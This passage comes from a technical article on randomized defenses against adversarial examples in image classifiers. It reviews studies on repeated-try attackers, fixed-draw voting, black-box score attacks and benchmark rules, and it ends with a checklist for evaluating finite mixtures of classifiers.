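A defender could choose the ensemble member with a secret function of the image, so that an exact copy always gets the same member. But the attacker could change one pixel slightly to get a new draw.

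### The case against randomness

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the effect of repeated tries the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. They compare a randomized classifier with a deterministic version that makes its random choices once and reuses them for every input. If the randomized classifier is right 90% of the time on every image, it is right on all ten of ten tries for only 35% of the images, while the deterministic version is still right on about 90%.

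They tested this on randomized smoothing, a defense that adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they recorded the labels of 100,000 noisy copies and grouped them into votes of different sizes. As the number of tries grew, the randomized version became less accurate than the deterministic one, even with the 100 copies per vote that the original defense used.

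Lucas and colleagues conclude that a randomized classifier is always more vulnerable to a persistent attacker, but their inequality holds on average over inputs, not for each one. If the fixed noise happens to produce the wrong label for an image, the deterministic version always gets that image wrong, while the randomized version is sometimes right.

The test also resubmitted unperturbed images. A white-box attacker who knows the fixed choice can design a perturbation for it. In matching pennies, a defender who always uses classifier A loses on the first try, while one who picks between two classifiers with equal probability has a 3% chance of surviving five tries. Whether randomness hurts against a persistent white-box attacker depends on how often each kind of input occurs, as in the two-member example.

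Lucas and colleagues also ran white-box PGD attacks on three randomized defenses and their deterministic versions. For smoothing, the randomized and deterministic versions were about equally robust once each vote used five or more noisy copies. The two versions also had nearly identical results for a defense that adds noise to an image and then refines it with an energy-based model, which scores how natural an input looks.

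The third defense, DiffPure, adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model. It had 88% robust accuracy with fresh noise and 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two fixed patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and using three matched the result with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues infer that most of the robustness comes from the deterministic noise removal. The experiment does not show whether the remaining 21 points are a real benefit of randomness or whether changing the noise made PGD less effective.

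Their other objection is that randomness makes testing harder. For deterministic classifiers, they propose searching a regular grid over a small slice (one to six dimensions) of the allowed ball. If the grid finds errors that PGD misses, the defense probably obscures its gradients. On an undefended network, a single PGD run found 92% of the vulnerable images that all the searches found together. On a defense known to obscure gradients, a single PGD run found 63%, while the grid found 95%. This check also works for a finite mixture, because an evaluator can run every member at each grid point and compute the exact expected error.

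### Fixing the draws in advance

A defender can replace a randomized classifier with a majority vote over draws fixed in advance, as explained earlier, but this may reduce robustness. A theorem in *Distributional Adversarial Loss* limits the loss. If the randomized classifier has adversarial risk $\varepsilon$, the deterministic one has, with high probability, a risk of little more than

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-2\eta}$$

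where $\eta$ is a safety margin for the vote. With $\eta=0.1$, the risk can rise to 2.5 times its original value. The earlier estimate of thousands of runs per CIFAR-10 image left out a constant factor of $100/\eta^2$. With that factor, the theorem requires some 87 million.

The paper's experiment used far fewer. In its networks, three-quarters of the first-layer filters were random and never trained. It compared a majority vote of eleven such networks, each trained with its own fixed filters, with a vote over 30 fresh draws of the filters. The fixed version had 63.0% accuracy under PGD and 67.0% under AutoAttack, while the randomized version had 62.5% and 65.9%. AutoAttack includes improved forms of PGD and should normally give lower accuracies, so these tests were probably too weak to establish either system's robustness. The fixed version also benefited from training eleven separate networks.

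Instead of sampling from a finite mixture, the defender can take a vote in which each member's weight is its probability. Suppose that three members are equally likely to be sampled and that each of the attacker's perturbations fools exactly one of them. The attacker beats the mixture a third of the time on the first try and 87% of the time within five tries, but never beats the vote. If one perturbation fools two members, the vote is always wrong, while the mixture is still right on a third of single tries. Voting therefore gives full protection on inputs where the attacker can fool only a minority of the members at once, but it removes the mixture's chance of a correct answer where the attacker can fool most of them.

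Voting also requires more computation. Fixing the noise in randomized smoothing invalidates its certificate, because the certificate relies on fresh noise to estimate how often each label is predicted, and an attacker who knows the fixed noise could optimize against it. Lucas and colleagues found that knowing the noise gave PGD essentially no advantage once the vote used at least five copies, but this does not prove that other attacks would fail.

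### Attackers who see only the outputs

Some research on randomized defenses assumes that the attacker cannot see the network's weights and can only submit inputs and read the outputs. This attacker is weaker than a white-box attacker, so robustness against it does not imply white-box robustness.

Even this attacker can deal with randomness by repeating queries. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), a simulated attacker submitted each probe several times and discarded those that received inconsistent answers. The paper's measure of attack success rose by 16.7%.

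Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, defend against attackers who can read a model's confidence scores. Such an attacker makes a small change to the image and keeps it if the gap between the true label's score and its closest rival shrinks. For each query, the defense multiplies all the logits by a new random factor $m$. If two classes have probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, the attacker sees new probabilities with the ratio

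$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'}=\Big(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\Big)^m$$

If two classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a factor of 0.5 changes them to 0.55 and 0.45, and a factor of 10 changes them to 0.98 and 0.02. The gap varies so much that the attacker can no longer tell which changes to the input help. The predicted label stays the same because the factor is always positive.

Their tests used the Square attack, a random search that changes square patches of the image. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.05, the attack succeeded on every image against an undefended ResNet-18. Random scaling with factors between 0.5 and 1,000 reduced its success rate to 43%.

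An attacker can counter the fluctuations by sending each image $k$ times and averaging the scores, which applies EOT without access to gradients. The table gives the attack's success rate in percent. The input-noise defense adds a small amount of random noise to each image. The first two rows come from a test on 2,000 images with at most 1,000 attack steps, and the other rows come from a separate test on 1,000 images.

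| Queries averaged | Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | Input noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5 | 36.3 | 56.8 |
| 10 | 55.5 | 42.5 | 82.7 |
| 25 | 62.5 | 75.7 | 97.0 |
| 100 | 74.1 | 73.2 | 83.7 |

Averaging roughly doubles the attack's success rate against random scaling, though scaling is still a better defense than input noise. Against input noise, the success rate falls when the number of queries averaged rises from 25 to 100, probably because averaging more queries leaves fewer steps within the limit of 10,000 queries. An attacker with a higher limit might therefore do better than the last row suggests. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that enough repeated observations could cancel the randomness, but argue that the repetition would make the attack expensive and easier to detect.

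The attacker may not need to average outputs, because rescaling the logits does not change the difference of logits ratio, one of AutoAttack's surrogate losses. If the logits are 3, 2 and 0, the gap between the first two is a third of the gap between the first and last, and it is still a third after scaling by 7 gives 21, 14 and 0. Under the paper's threat model, the attacker receives the scaled logits and could therefore compute this ratio exactly from a single query. The paper's adaptive attack averages the outputs instead, so its results do not measure how well the defense would resist this simpler approach.

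Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that a defense should mislead the attacker consistently rather than randomly. Their deterministic method alters the returned probabilities so that the direction an attacker infers from them points away from the true one. Because this bias is constant, the attacker can't remove it by averaging, as they could with random variation.

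Javeri and colleagues compared their defense with random scaling on ImageNet, using a vision transformer. When the attacker averaged ten queries, the Square attack succeeded on 36.2% of images against random scaling. For their own defense, they report a worst case of 30.1% across two adaptive attacks, but the ordinary Square attack succeeded on 33.8% of images against it. The worst case is therefore at least 33.8%, and the advantage over random scaling shrinks to about two points on 1,000 images, which could be due to chance.

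Deterministic distortions also have weaknesses. Dashtbani and colleagues attacked an earlier defense that distorts the attacker's loss into a wave shape. They used a search that reverses direction whenever it gets stuck, which raised the attack's success rate from 46% to 81%.

Random scaling and gradient confusion both leave the predicted label unchanged, so every perturbation that fools the original network also fools the protected one, and neither defense provides any white-box robustness. An attacker who uses only the labels can also ignore both defenses, although such attacks usually take many more queries. Neither study tested a mixture of separately trained classifiers.

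Another kind of limited attacker prepares perturbations on a substitute network and hopes that they transfer to the target. In *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, Koziak and Guo (2026) defend networks that keep updating themselves on incoming images. Their method makes four random variations of each image, discards whichever of the five versions agrees least with the others, and pools the predictions for the rest. Under transferred attacks, accuracy on a set of paintings was about 73% with the defense and 5% without it.

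Koziak and Guo then tested an attacker who knew about the variations and used expectation over transformation (EOT). Accuracy fell to between 13% and 18% when the attacker sampled one set of variations per step, and to 6% or 7% when the attacker sampled eight. They call this a genuine negative result and limit their claims to transferred attacks.

### Benchmark rules and disputed defenses

RobustBench excludes classifiers with any randomness in the forward pass, the computation that turns an input into a label. According to Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, its organizers reasoned that such defenses often hamper gradient-based attacks without making the classifier much more robust. AutoAttack has a mode for randomized classifiers that runs two versions of PGD, one with cross-entropy and one with the difference of logits ratio, and averages the gradient over 20 runs of the classifier at each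 step. This is a reasonable first test for a defense with countless possible draws, but it suits a finite mixture poorly. Twenty draws miss a member with a weight of 0.1 about 12% of the time, and averaging the gradients of a surrogate loss can produce perturbations that fool no member.

The history of transformation defenses helps explain the benchmark's caution. The random resizing defense of Xie and colleagues took second place in a 2017 competition before Athalye and colleagues broke it. Raff and colleagues then proposed Barrage of Random Transforms, which applies many random changes to each image, and argued that even an all-knowing attacker would find the randomness hard to get around. It performed well on ImageNet, but Sitawarin and colleagues broke it three years later. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also describe a public dispute over a defense by Panousis and colleagues that makes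 random choices inside the network. The RobustBench organizers found that this defense was not robust under a simple adaptation of AutoAttack.

### A checklist for testing a finite mixture

A finite mixture is easier to test than these defenses, because an evaluator can run every member and needs no sampling. The failures described so far suggest five steps:

1. Count errors exactly. For each perturbed image, run all the members and add up the probabilities of those that are wrong. Use this total, not a surrogate loss, to choose between perturbations.
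2. Attack each member alone with a strong single-network attack, and score the results against the full mixture. This puts a ceiling on the mixture's robust accuracy, and for BAT the ceiling was below the published figure.
3. Run several joint attacks, because none is reliably the strongest. Include the averaged-loss attack, ARC and LCA, with restarts and different member orders. Keep the most damaging perturbation for each image.
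4. Test deterministic alternatives in the same way, including the most robust member and a vote among the members, and report the computation that each requires. Lucas and colleagues likewise recommend testing a deterministic version of any randomized defense.
5. Report accuracy after repeated tries as well as after one.

The fifth step requires no new attacks, but it does require the error for each image. If $e_i$ is the highest expected error found on image $i$, the accuracy after $k$ tries is the average of $(1-e_i)^k$ over the $N$ test images:

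$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-e_i)^k$$

Two mixtures with the same robust accuracy on a single try can differ greatly when the attacker gets several. Suppose one is always wrong on half of the images under attack and always right on the rest, while the other is wrong half the time on every image. Both have 50% robust accuracy for a single try. After five tries, the first still has 50% and the second has about 3%.
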